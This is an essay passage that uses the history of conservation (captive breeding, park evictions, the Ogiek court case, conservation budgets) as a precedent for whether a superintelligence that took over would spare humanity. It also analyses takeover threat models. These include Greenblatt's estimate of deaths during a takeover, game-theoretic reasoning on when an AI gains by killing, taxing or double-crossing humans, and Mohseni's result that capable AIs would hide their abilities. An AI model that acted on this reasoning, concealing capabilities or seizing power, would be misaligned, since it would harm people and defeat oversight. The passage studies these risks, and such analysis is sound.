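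Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, raised a different problem. He expects an AI to lose its concern for existing beings as it thinks harder about that concern. He suspects that he too, after long reflection, might see no reason to favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. He compares this to someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked that people in the future will do nothing for the gods in the sky. Those people do nothing because they no longer believe the gods exist, not because they have become callous. An AI might similarly decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea, or direct its kindness towards some idealised humanlike mind that fitted the concept better than we do.

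Christiano doesn't believe that humans would lose 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing beings if they had time to reflect. Greenblatt thought that even after reflection he would probably want to keep people alive if they preferred to live. Another participant argued that an agent will avoid any reflection that it foresees leading to a horrifying result. That argument doesn't answer the example of the gods very well, because the people who stopped worshipping them mostly didn't foresee this and weren't horrified afterwards.

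Christiano and Soares disagree about whether ordinary caring includes stopping when the other party objects. Christiano thinks nearly any recognisable form of caring does. Soares thinks this is only one of many ways caring could work, and that humans have it only partly and an AI would probably lack it. If Christiano is right, being able to speak protects people well against being killed, since they can see that coming and refuse, but much less against gradual changes that they welcome. If Habryka is right, it protects them only as long as the listener still cares what they want.

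Christiano's example also does not consider humans who are vastly better at persuasion than the aliens. A superintelligence could probably get most people to agree to most things, and agreement obtained that way would be worth little. It would also hardly need to ask, because it could predict their answers. Speech would then matter mainly as a sign that humans are beings whose refusal ought to count, and the AI would have to accept this.

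### People who lived in the parks

Conservation has also affected many people who could object. Governments have often created parks by removing the people who lived there, or by forbidding them to hunt, farm or graze animals on the land.

Nobody knows how many people this has displaced. In 2001 the sociologist Charles Geisler and a colleague estimated that the figure for Africa was between 900,000 and 14.4 million. The range is so wide because they didn't count evictions, but multiplied the area of protected land by a low and a high guess at how densely people had lived on it. In 2006 Michael Cernea and Kai Schmidt-Soltau estimated from studies of 12 parks in central Africa that the parks had displaced well over 100,000 people. A group of conservationists who had worked in the region replied that they could find no evidence of such removals. Part of the dispute was about definitions, since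 Cernea and Schmidt-Soltau counted people who had lost the use of a forest as well as people who had lost their homes. Also in 2006, Dan Brockington and James Igoe reviewed the published cases and found that most involved parks set up before 1980, and that there was no information on most of the world's protected areas.

Even the low estimates amount to a great many people, many of whom protested. Some formally agreed to leave. In 1958 twelve Maasai elders signed away their people's rights in the western Serengeti, in what is now Tanzania, and the colonial government promised them water and continued use of the nearby Ngorongoro highlands. It is doubtful that they fully understood the document. In 1975 the government of independent Tanzania banned farming in Ngorongoro as well. The elders had accepted one step without being able to control the next, which is close to what Soares fears.

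Christiano's claim is about how people treat those they are trying to help, so these evictions don't test it directly. The officials were trying to help elephants and forests, and the residents were in the way. But a superintelligence might care slightly about humans and also want the land they live on, in which case the park residents would be a better comparison than the aliens.

The residents fared better than surplus baboons. Governments moved them and sometimes burned their houses, but rarely set out to kill them. This was because people have moral and legal rules against killing humans, not because the residents could speak. Those rules also protect humans who can't talk, such as babies, but a superintelligence might have no such rules.

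### The Ogiek in court

The Ogiek are a people of about 20,000, most of whom live in and around Kenya's Mau Forest, where they traditionally hunted and kept bees. Governments have been trying to move them since colonial times. In 2000 Kenya's High Court rejected one of their suits, partly because they had taken up farming and no longer lived as they once had. The court treated their claim to the forest as if it depended on their staying the same, much as a conservation programme might.

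In 2009 the Kenya Forest Service gave the Ogiek 30 days to leave, saying the forest was a vital source of water and needed protection. Their organisations complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which took the case to the African Court. In May 2017 the court found that Kenya had violated their rights to land, religion, culture and development, among others. It accepted that a state may protect a forest, but found no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the damage. Other settlers, logging and the government's own decisions to give away forest land had caused much of it.

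In June 2022 the court ordered Kenya to pay about 158 million shillings, then worth around $1.3 million, and to give the Ogiek collective title to their land within two years. In November 2023, while the order was in force, Kenyan officials evicted about 700 Ogiek from part of the forest and destroyed their homes. Kenya had not granted the title when the deadline passed in 2024.

The Ogiek won when they reached judges who didn't answer to the Kenyan government and who applied a treaty that recognised their claim. They had already objected for generations, and had sued in Kenya and lost, so being able to speak and sue doesn't fully explain the victory. They also needed the Commission to bring the case for them, because Kenya doesn't let its citizens sue it in the African Court directly.

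The snail darter, which couldn't say anything, did about as well. It also won in court and then lost to a government that could ignore or change the result. Marius had no legal protection that applied, and the 27,000 people who spoke for him achieved nothing. Legal standing produced the victories, which lasted only as long as those in power respected them. After a takeover, humans would have no court to appeal to, even though they could still speak.

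Being able to speak changed what the Ogiek won. They asked for their land back, and the court ordered Kenya to return it as well as pay them. Nobody can find out whether a condor would rather live on a cliff in Arizona or be fed regularly in San Diego. People who can explain what they want can get help that suits them, if the stronger party is willing to help.

There is also some evidence that objections can influence people who are not legally compelled to respond. At a 2003 world congress on parks in Durban, indigenous delegates complained about evictions, and the congress called for parks to respect their rights and return land taken without consent. Large conservation groups have since adopted policies that require local people's agreement. No court made them do this, but donors and journalists were watching, and the groups have often failed to follow their own policies.

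The ability to object therefore makes human survival slightly more likely than the record of captive breeding suggests. It should affect how people live more than whether they survive, because an AI that cared about human wishes would already know that most people want to stay alive. An AI that wants people to get what they want has a reason to listen to their objections, but one that only wants humans to exist could understand every objection and still decide that a population of 400 was enough.

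## Bargaining power and the ability to resist

An AI that doesn't care about people or what they want may still have to take into account what they can do. A condor can't help its keepers or do them much harm. Humans can work, invent things and keep machines running, but they can also sabotage power lines, go to war and build more AIs. An AI therefore has a reason to keep humans alive, because they are useful, and a reason to kill them, because they are dangerous.

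### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to the hope that a superintelligence will trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) asks why they don't, noting that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for and couldn't take by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to cracks or smelling smoke inside a wall.

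She also estimates the ants' wages. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might be enough to tempt them away from foraging. For that, the colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

Grace thinks we miss out on trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. An ant may also be unable to remember a bargain for five minutes. Even a single message would help both sides. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, nobody would need to poison them. Condor keepers would also very much like to tell the birds which carcasses contain lead. An AI can talk to humans, so it could at least ask them to get out of its way.

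Being able to talk doesn't guarantee fair trade, though. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and used speech to give orders and make threats. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas humans will at some point have less to offer an AI than ants could offer us. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while after AIs become powerful. Soares, partly answering her, thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't need to be paid.

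### Comparative advantage and its limits

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to think that even someone who is worse at everything can find work. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than its trading partner does. Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, and each country wants 30 of each.

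| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time at this price of two buns per hot dog, because in the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5.

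Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but objects that it assumes Sylvania will continue to exist. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's fields would save it two, a selfish Freedonia would seize them, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land. Horses could still pull things after the tractor arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about three million by 1960.

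He adds that a seller must also be the cheapest source. Earth receives a little less than half a billionth of the sun's light, and the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Even if Arnault wants an Oreo, nobody can sell him one for $77 when shops charge less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a version of this for AI. If several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, competition leaves each group with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the goods.

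Whether an AI gains from keeping humans alive depends partly on which resources it is short of. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an AI that has too few computer chips. People don't need AI chips to live, so it could hire them for jobs that would otherwise use chips, and give them energy or medicines in return. If it is short of energy instead, human workers use up what it lacks, and it does better to let them starve. But chip factories need energy and land, so an AI that wanted more chips would probably end up wanting the resources people live on. Noah Smith, an economics writer, thinks comparative advantage could keep most humans in well-paid work, but he allows for a similar exception.

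Mohseni works out how useful humans have to be. Let θ be the share of its full output that an AI could produce without any human contribution, and let x be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about humans, an exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

x < 1 − θ.

Suppose people need a tenth of total output to survive. An AI that would lose 15 per cent of output without them gains by giving them that tenth, but an AI that would lose only 5 per cent doesn't. The result depends on how much the AI relies on people, not on how capable it is. People could survive on much less than they had before AI, so they might live for some time after their share began to shrink. But once the AI can produce as much without people as with them (θ = 1), it loses by leaving them anything, if it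 doesn't care about them and they can't harm it.

Something similar has happened inside cells. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years because their hosts need them. Mohseni cites a microbe called *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

### Living off human work

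A superintelligence might also take what humans produce without paying for it, which would still give it a reason to keep them alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that wants zinc for making paperclips, while humans own the zinc and can neither punish the AI nor flee. If it steals everything, it gets a large payoff S once and only a small payoff s in each later period, because people stop producing much. If it takes a moderate amount, like a tax, it gets T every period. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Then it prefers taxing when

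δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, with S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, it taxes if δ is at least 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and therefore to behave like a rational autocrat. He warns that developers who build short-sighted AIs in the hope that they will seek less power could make them more predatory.

The model assumes that the AI can't easily replace the miners. If it could remove people and run the mines with robots, s would be larger than T, and taxing wouldn't be worthwhile however patient the AI was. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want human output, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to his argument too. People in this model are like dairy cows. Soares points out that we keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their parts into something more useful than a cow, and that their numbers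 might collapse if laboratories learned to grow good meat.

### Promises made before a takeover

Several researchers want humans to make deals with AIs while humans still have something AIs need. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose that the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. At present an AI's owner can switch it off or retrain it at will. They think this puts humans and a moderately powerful misaligned AI in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

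A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But an ordinary court could enforce a contract under which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every such exchange, then 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade can make lasting peace the best choice for both, although each must still trust the other not to strike first.

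An AI's incentive to keep the peace, however, depends on how much trade is still to come, because it would keep its past earnings if it attacked. On these figures, even an AI that had traded profitably for years would gain by attacking a peaceful humanity once it expected fewer than 1,667 further exchanges. Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme fails if human labour loses its value. They also say that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it could attack without real loss or risk, though they think only a very powerful AI could do so.

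People have broken many promises after becoming stronger. In 1868, after failing to defeat the Lakota and their allies on the northern plains, the United States signed a treaty that gave the Lakota a reservation including the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million in compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land. They won even this much because the United States had courts that could rule against it.

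An AI might keep its word after a takeover for other reasons. Training might have made it genuinely value honesty, or it might want other AIs to trust it, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that cheating humans would damage its reputation. It might also need people for a while. Only this last reason comes from human bargaining power, and it would disappear once the AI no longer needed people.

Deals with weaker AIs look more promising. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AIs that conspire against their developers, but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over, to help make later AIs safe. Such an AI may have few better options, whereas one that could take over probably wouldn't want the deal, according to a summary of the paper by one of its authors. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* favours a similar policy, and also suggests that developers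 explain the situation to AIs and offer them alternatives to working for humans.

Humans also have trouble making believable promises to an AI, because they control so much of what it sees that it can't easily check what they tell it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses this problem. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends looking for deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. The AI must also want something that humans can give it, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out how hard it is to discuss this without treating AIs as people.

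Quick deals of this kind could make a takeover less likely, which may be the most valuable thing humans can get from an AI by bargaining. They would do little for humans after a takeover, because a deal completed within a month doesn't oblige anyone to leave people their farmland a century later.

### Humans as a threat

Condors cannot build a rival to the Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects them, but Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks the second could cause the first real trouble even if humans alone could not. To prevent this, the AI would have to monitor people who were trying hard to evade it, or make everything it built robust against a rival, and Soares thinks it would find killing everyone easier.

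A commenter on his essay replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, using few resources compared with what it takes to keep the human alive. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the risk from humans negligible with less than a trillionth of its resources. The AI might not need to watch people closely either. Building a superintelligence takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a small number of factories. An AI that held all the power could shut those factories or keep them for itself. So Soares's argument seems much stronger for an AI that is still fighting for control than for one that has already won.

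The ability to fight can also protect people. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might set up a "dead hand" system to destroy things an AI values if it took over. But such a system would give the AI a reason to strike early and fast, before anyone could use it.

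The smallpox virus may be the closest humans have come to conserving a species that is dangerous to them. Vaccination had eliminated it from the wild by 1980, but one laboratory in the United States and another in Russia still keep it frozen, where people think it can't hurt them. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying it, partly because scientists want it for research. An AI that wanted to preserve humans but feared them could similarly kill them all and keep only frozen human cells.

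### Deaths in the takeover itself

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt roughly estimates how many people an AI might kill to gain or keep power, separately from deaths that industrial growth might cause later. Assuming that industrial growth doesn't wipe humans out, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 per cent of people in expectation (about two billion of the present population), with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

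The 25 per cent is an average over very different outcomes, since Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill most people or almost no one. If everyone dies in 5 per cent of cases, an average of about 21 per cent of people must die in the remaining cases. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guess.

He expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. An AI that had seized only part of the world's power might kill most people to avoid losing it again. Failed attempts to take power could be deadly too, and if there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic.

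Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could also help the AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Until it had enough robots, it would need people to run power stations and repair its computers, and they would presumably work better if they expected to live.

The slight concern for humans that the conservation argument relies on would probably not help much during a takeover. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small wish to keep people alive could protect most of them from industrial growth, but would be unlikely to prevent many deaths in the takeover. An AI would probably give up its best chance of winning only if human lives were among its main concerns. American officials removed whale protections when they decided these might interfere with a war, even though the officials were in much less danger than an AI fighting for control of the world would be.

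### Before and after the AI is secure

Both the leverage that humans have over an AI and the danger they pose to it should shrink as it becomes more powerful. Mohseni's model includes the damage that humans could do to an AI if bargaining failed. Call this γ, measured as a share of what the AI could produce with everything at its disposal. An uncaring AI will agree to leave people as well off as they were before only if

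x < 1 − θ + γ.

The AI's independence, θ, rises as machines take over human jobs. The share of its output that people could destroy, γ, falls if that output grows faster than people's ability to damage it. An attack that would destroy a twentieth of the AI's output today would destroy only 1/20,000 of it after that output had grown a thousandfold.

These changes make relations between humans and the AI unstable until the AI is secure. An AI that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise to keep today's terms, so humans have a reason to stop its development while they can. Capable AIs can foresee this. Mohseni shows that if concealment is easy enough and highly capable AIs aren't too common, all highly capable AIs will hide their abilities, including those that wish humans well. Humans might then not realize they were losing their leverage until it was gone.

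The danger is probably greatest when an AI is strong enough to win a fight with humanity but not strong enough to win easily. It would then have its strongest reasons both to bargain with people and to kill them. Later it would have little reason to do either. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. That is true of deliberate attacks, but an AI with nothing to fear from people could still want their land.

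Ranchers and government hunters in the American West killed wolves because they ate livestock, and by the late 1920s Yellowstone National Park had no packs left. In 1995, when wolves were a much smaller threat to most Americans' livelihoods, the government began to bring them back. It could do this only because wolves had survived in Canada. Humans might have no such refuge from a superintelligence, and any fondness it developed for them once they no longer threatened it would come too late for those it had already killed.

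If Greenblatt's guesses are about right, the ability to resist makes human extinction slightly more likely than the conservation precedent suggests, and makes any particular person much more likely to die. Bargaining power lowers these risks, but mostly by reducing the chance of a takeover or by protecting people whom the AI needs for a time. Once an AI was secure, it would have about as little to gain or fear from humans as we have from condors. People would then survive only if it cared enough about them to leave them the resources they need.

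## What conservation costs and what sparing humanity would cost

People spend about 0.2% of world output on looking after nature. A superintelligence could probably leave humans what they need by giving up less than a billionth of what it would eventually own. Sparing humans would therefore take a far smaller share of the owner's wealth than conservation does, but the AI would give up vastly more in absolute terms.

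### What people spend on nature

The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) puts global spending on "nature-based solutions" at $220 billion in 2023, up 5 per cent on the year before. The term means protecting, restoring or sustainably managing ecosystems in ways that also benefit people. Governments paid about nine-tenths of the total, which was about 0.2 per cent of world output of roughly $110 trillion a year.

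Much of that money does little for endangered species. It includes $66 billion that governments spent on sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and about $15 billion for wastewater. Roughly $82 billion, less than 0.1% of world output, went to protecting biodiversity and landscapes, which is closer to what people mean when they cite conservation as a precedent.

UNEP estimates that spending must reach $571 billion a year by 2030 to meet the targets governments have agreed on biodiversity, climate and land. That would be 0.5 per cent of world output, and about $350 billion a year more than is spent now. Meanwhile, $7.3 trillion a year goes into activities that damage nature. Government subsidies make up $2.4 trillion of this, about twelve times what governments spend on preventing or repairing the damage.

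Older estimates of the shortfall vary widely because they count different things. In 2012 Donal McCarthy and his colleagues put the cost of reducing the extinction risk of all known threatened species at between $3.4 billion and $4.8 billion a year, and the cost of protecting and managing the most important sites for wildlife on land at about $76 billion a year. Spending on threatened birds was 12 per cent of what was needed. In 2020 Andrew Deutz and his colleagues estimated that the world was spending $124 billion to $143 billion a year on biodiversity and needed to spend $722 billion to $967 billion, much of it on changing how people farm.

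Keeping known species from dying out is thus much cheaper than repairing their ecosystems. The conservation precedent depends mainly on preventing extinction, which people haven't fully funded either.

### What single collections and programmes cost

NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* puts the cost of operating the Svalbard seed vault that year at 3.8 million Swedish kronor (about €350,000), or 25 cents per seed sample. Only a fifth of the money went on handling seeds and dealing with the genebanks that send them, and the vault's advisory panel cost almost as much.

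The building costs extra. The Norwegian government's *The government proposes to allocate 100 million NOK* (2018) announced a first grant of about €10 million for upgrades, enough to pay NordGen's bill for nearly 30 years. The genebanks also have to grow, pack and ship the seeds, and many can do so only with outside money. With donor funding, 38 genebanks made their first deposits between 2023 and 2025. The genebanks will also have to replace the samples as they age.

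Living animals cost far more to keep than seeds. *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial Costs of Integrating Biobanking* (Howell, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) gives an average cost of A$200,000 a year for an Australian captive breeding programme, and up to A$1.2 million for some well-known species. A programme may have to run for decades.

Separate yearly accounts for frozen cell collections are rare, but Howell and colleagues show how one can reduce the cost of keeping live animals. They model a koala colony that must keep 90 per cent of its genetic diversity for a century, or 14 koala generations. Inbreeding builds up with every generation in a closed colony, and the colony needs an effective population size (Ne) of about 67, calculated with Frankham's equation.

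Now suppose that keepers fertilise each generation with frozen sperm from the founders. Half of every koala's genes then come straight from the founders, and inbreeding after t generations is only

F(t) = [1 − (1/2)^t] / (2Ne).

In this case, inbreeding levels off at 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, so an effective size of 5 is enough to keep inbreeding at 10 per cent. The actual colony would be larger than the effective size in both cases, but the keepers would have far fewer koalas to feed in this one.

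These savings depend on being able to turn frozen cells into animals, and freezing is cheap partly because it leaves that harder work for later. For the black-footed ferret, the research needed to do this with frozen sperm cost $4.2 million. Taronga, an Australian zoo organisation, has frozen sperm from all 28 founder males of its Booroolong frog colony, but its researchers were still investigating whether they could produce offspring from it when they wrote *Cryopreservation Cooling Rate Impacts Post-Thaw Sperm Motility and Survival in Litoria booroolongensis*.

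### Cheap rescues that nobody pays for

A team led by the biologist Dalia Conde estimated the cost of saving 841 endangered species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians that each live at a single site. According to University of Southern Denmark's *These 15 species have the lowest chances for survival* (2015), protecting and managing their habitats would cost $1.3 billion a year, or about $1.5 million per species. Backup populations in zoos would cost another $160 million, or about $190,000 per species. The habitat cost is roughly a hundred-thousandth of world output, and American defence spending was more than 500 times as large.

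Conde's team thought that 39 per cent of the species had good prospects if people acted, and that 15 species had very poor prospects. Some of those 15 live in politically unstable places or where a town is likely to spread, and zoos may not know how to breed them.

Some species are much cheaper to save than others. According to *The price of conserving avian phylogenetic diversity*, moving the blue-crowned laughingthrush, a critically endangered songbird, to a lower extinction-risk category would cost about a thousandth as much as doing the same for the California condor.

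No one controls the whole world's income. Someone who did could pay for everything on the list if they cared enough about these species to spend even a hundred-thousandth of it on them. As things are, a sum that is trivial for the world can be enormous for the wildlife department of the country where the frog lives, and each possible donor can leave others to pay. An AI that owned everything would have neither problem.

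In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also points out that people and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny aims that require few resources but have little to do with their other work, because arranging them takes more effort than anyone thinks they are worth. He suspects that AIs running a huge industrial expansion would be better able to attend to such details.

The unfunded rescues therefore count somewhat against the hope that a slightly caring AI would spare humans, but less than one might infer from the number of neglected species. The failure to fund them comes partly from money being divided among many owners with separate budgets, and otherwise from indifference. Hardly anyone outside Sri Lanka has thought about the Zorro bubble-nest frog, and even an inexpensive rescue won't be funded if nobody cares about the species.

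### Sunlight and food for eight billion people

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with machines that collect its light. Leaving a gap for the Earth would cost it the light that passes through the gap. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / (4πd²) = (R / 2d)².

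The Earth has a radius R of 6.37 million metres and is d = 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts R²/(4d²) = 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky applied this same share to Arnault's fortune. Ord (2021) puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts in *The Edges of Our Universe*, so the Earth's part is about 1.8 × 10^17 watts.

Keeping people fed takes much less. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, which averages close to 100 watts over the day. Eight billion people therefore consume about 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky notes in his essay for MIRI. That is 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output, and about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

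The 800 gigawatts cover only the energy in the food. Growing it takes much more, because crops capture very little of the light that falls on them, and people also use energy to heat houses and run factories. Ord estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts of power, fifteen times what our bodies use but only 3 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output.

Human power use might not stay at its present level. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take less than 500 years to equal the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. So the cost of sparing humans depends on whether the AI lets their power use keep growing or holds it where it is now. This question doesn't arise for condors, whose population stops growing when they run out of nesting sites or food.

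### What a delay would cost

Greenblatt thinks an AI that spared humans would lose mainly time, rather than sunlight or matter, because taking care not to kill them would slow its expansion a little. He guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

Sparing humanity might delay an AI's industrial growth because of the heat that industry gives off. If humanity's power use of 12 trillion watts doubled 14 times, it would exceed the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. The waste heat would be deadly long before that. A planet that has to shed twice as much heat warms until its absolute temperature is about 19 per cent higher, because the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of temperature. On the simplest calculation, the Earth would warm by almost 50 degrees Celsius. An AI that wanted people to survive outdoors would have to stop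 expanding its industry on Earth several doublings earlier and build the rest in space. If its factories doubled every two weeks and this set it back two doublings, the delay would be about a month.

Such a delay matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that a signal or ship leaving today at the speed of light could eventually get to anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That region holds about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius r shrinks by about one light year every year, measured so that the general expansion of space doesn't count. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, the fraction lost in a year is about

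3/r = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies a year. A month's delay would lose a twelfth as much, one part in 60 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy.

These figures support Greenblatt's claim that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. A five-year delay would lose them a full billionth, so the loss would stay within a billionth even if the delay were 60 times the month he estimates. The result also doesn't depend much on the speed of the AI's ships. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but a delay would put nearly the same proportion of it out of reach.

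Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. An AI that gave humans the Sun and all its planets forever would lose at most one star in 10^21, less than a ten-billionth of what it would lose by waiting a month. The starlight wasted during that month is also negligible if, as Ord thinks possible, an advanced civilisation can get energy from matter much more efficiently than stars do.

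An AI might even want to wait, since Ord calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the ships faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by more than one part in 5 billion. If the departure date depends on how long the engineering takes, the weeks that the AI spends avoiding harm to humans may not delay the ships at all.

This assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, far fewer galaxies would move permanently out of reach, and the AI would lose less by delaying. It also assumes that the AI is patient. An AI that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would value everything about 0.4 per cent less if it had to wait a month, a loss about 250 million times as large as the one Ord's figures imply.

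The claim that sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources also depends on the AI being able to leave the solar system. If it could neither leave nor mine the Sun, the Earth would make up about a five-hundredth of the mass of the planets and about half the mass of the rocky ones, so leaving the Earth intact would be a real sacrifice. Almost everyone who makes this claim is comparing the Earth with resources that the AI doesn't yet have.

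### The two bills compared

The figures below are rough. The dollar amounts are shares of one year's world output and recur every year, while a delay happens once.

| What the owner gives up | Fraction of what it has or could reach | Absolute amount |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | | |
| All spending on nature-based solutions, 2023 | 2 × 10^-3 of world output | $220 billion a year |
| UNEP's target for 2030 | 5 × 10^-3 | $571 billion a year |
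| Habitat for 841 single-site species | 1 × 10^-5 | $1.3 billion a year |
| Zoo populations of the same species | 1.5 × 10^-6 | $160 million a year |
| Operating the Svalbard seed vault | 4 × 10^-9 | about $400,000 a year |
| **A superintelligence** | | |
| Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output | 1.8 × 10^17 watts |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output | 800 gigawatts |
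| One year's delay | 2 × 10^-10 of reachable galaxies | 3 galaxies |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10^-11 of reachable galaxies | a quarter of a galaxy |

The seed vault is one of the cheapest conservation projects, yet it takes a share of human wealth eight times as large as the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Proportionally, people spend about a hundred million times as much on nature as the AI would lose from a month's delay.

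In absolute terms the comparison is reversed, because a superintelligence would give up far more to spare humanity than people give up to conserve a species, as when the Duke of Bedford gave up some grass. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 15,000 times as much power as humanity uses. A quarter of a galaxy contains billions of stars, and no human has ever been in a position to turn down anything comparable.

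The relevant column depends on whether the AI cares about the share of its resources it gives up or the absolute amount. If it cares about the share, human survival is considerably more likely than the conservation record suggests, because the AI would need only a minute fraction of the generosity that people already show to nature. If it cares about the amount, survival is less likely, because the AI could use those billions of stars for something it values more.

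### Cheaper ways to keep a species

The owner can also spend less by preserving less. Keeping Conde's 841 species in zoos would cost about an eighth as much as protecting their habitats, and storing their cells would presumably cost even less.

Greenblatt ranks the AI's options in a similar order. Preserving the Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic damage to its environment, would take the most resources, though he thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people physically alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans outside would take less. Keeping people only as uploads, which are digital copies made by scanning their brains, would take the least, which he estimates at about a trillionth or possibly less.

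By Ord's figures, an AI that delayed its expansion into space by just under two days would lose about a trillionth of the reachable universe. An AI that cared about humans only enough to accept that loss would scan everyone quickly and then take the planet. Greenblatt counts this as killing people unless they agree to it or would accept it on reflection, and many people would not.

Storing a record of humanity could take even fewer resources. One person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the genomes of everyone alive would fit into about six billion gigabytes, and much less after compression, since people's genomes are nearly identical. These files would preserve the human species in roughly the way that frozen sperm preserves a frog species, but they wouldn't preserve anyone's memories.

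People don't always choose the cheapest substitute for a wild population. *Evaluating the Contribution of North American Zoos and Aquariums* covers 74 endangered species. Zoos spent $9.6 million a year on them, while federal agencies spent $146.4 million and states spent $7.9 million. Government agencies work mostly on animals in the wild. The law requires much of that work, but many people also think that keeping condors in captivity doesn't really achieve the goal of conservation.

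People's goals in conserving crops are easier to meet. A breeder needs the seed, whether or not the field it came from still exists, so cold storage in the Arctic meets nearly all of the breeder's needs.

An AI would likewise choose among its substitutes according to what it valued about humans. Because keeping a record takes few resources, something human is more likely to survive a takeover. But such easy substitutes are bad news for people who want to go on living on the Earth, because an AI with a very weak preference for preserving something human could satisfy it without them.

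### Competing for a place and competing for time

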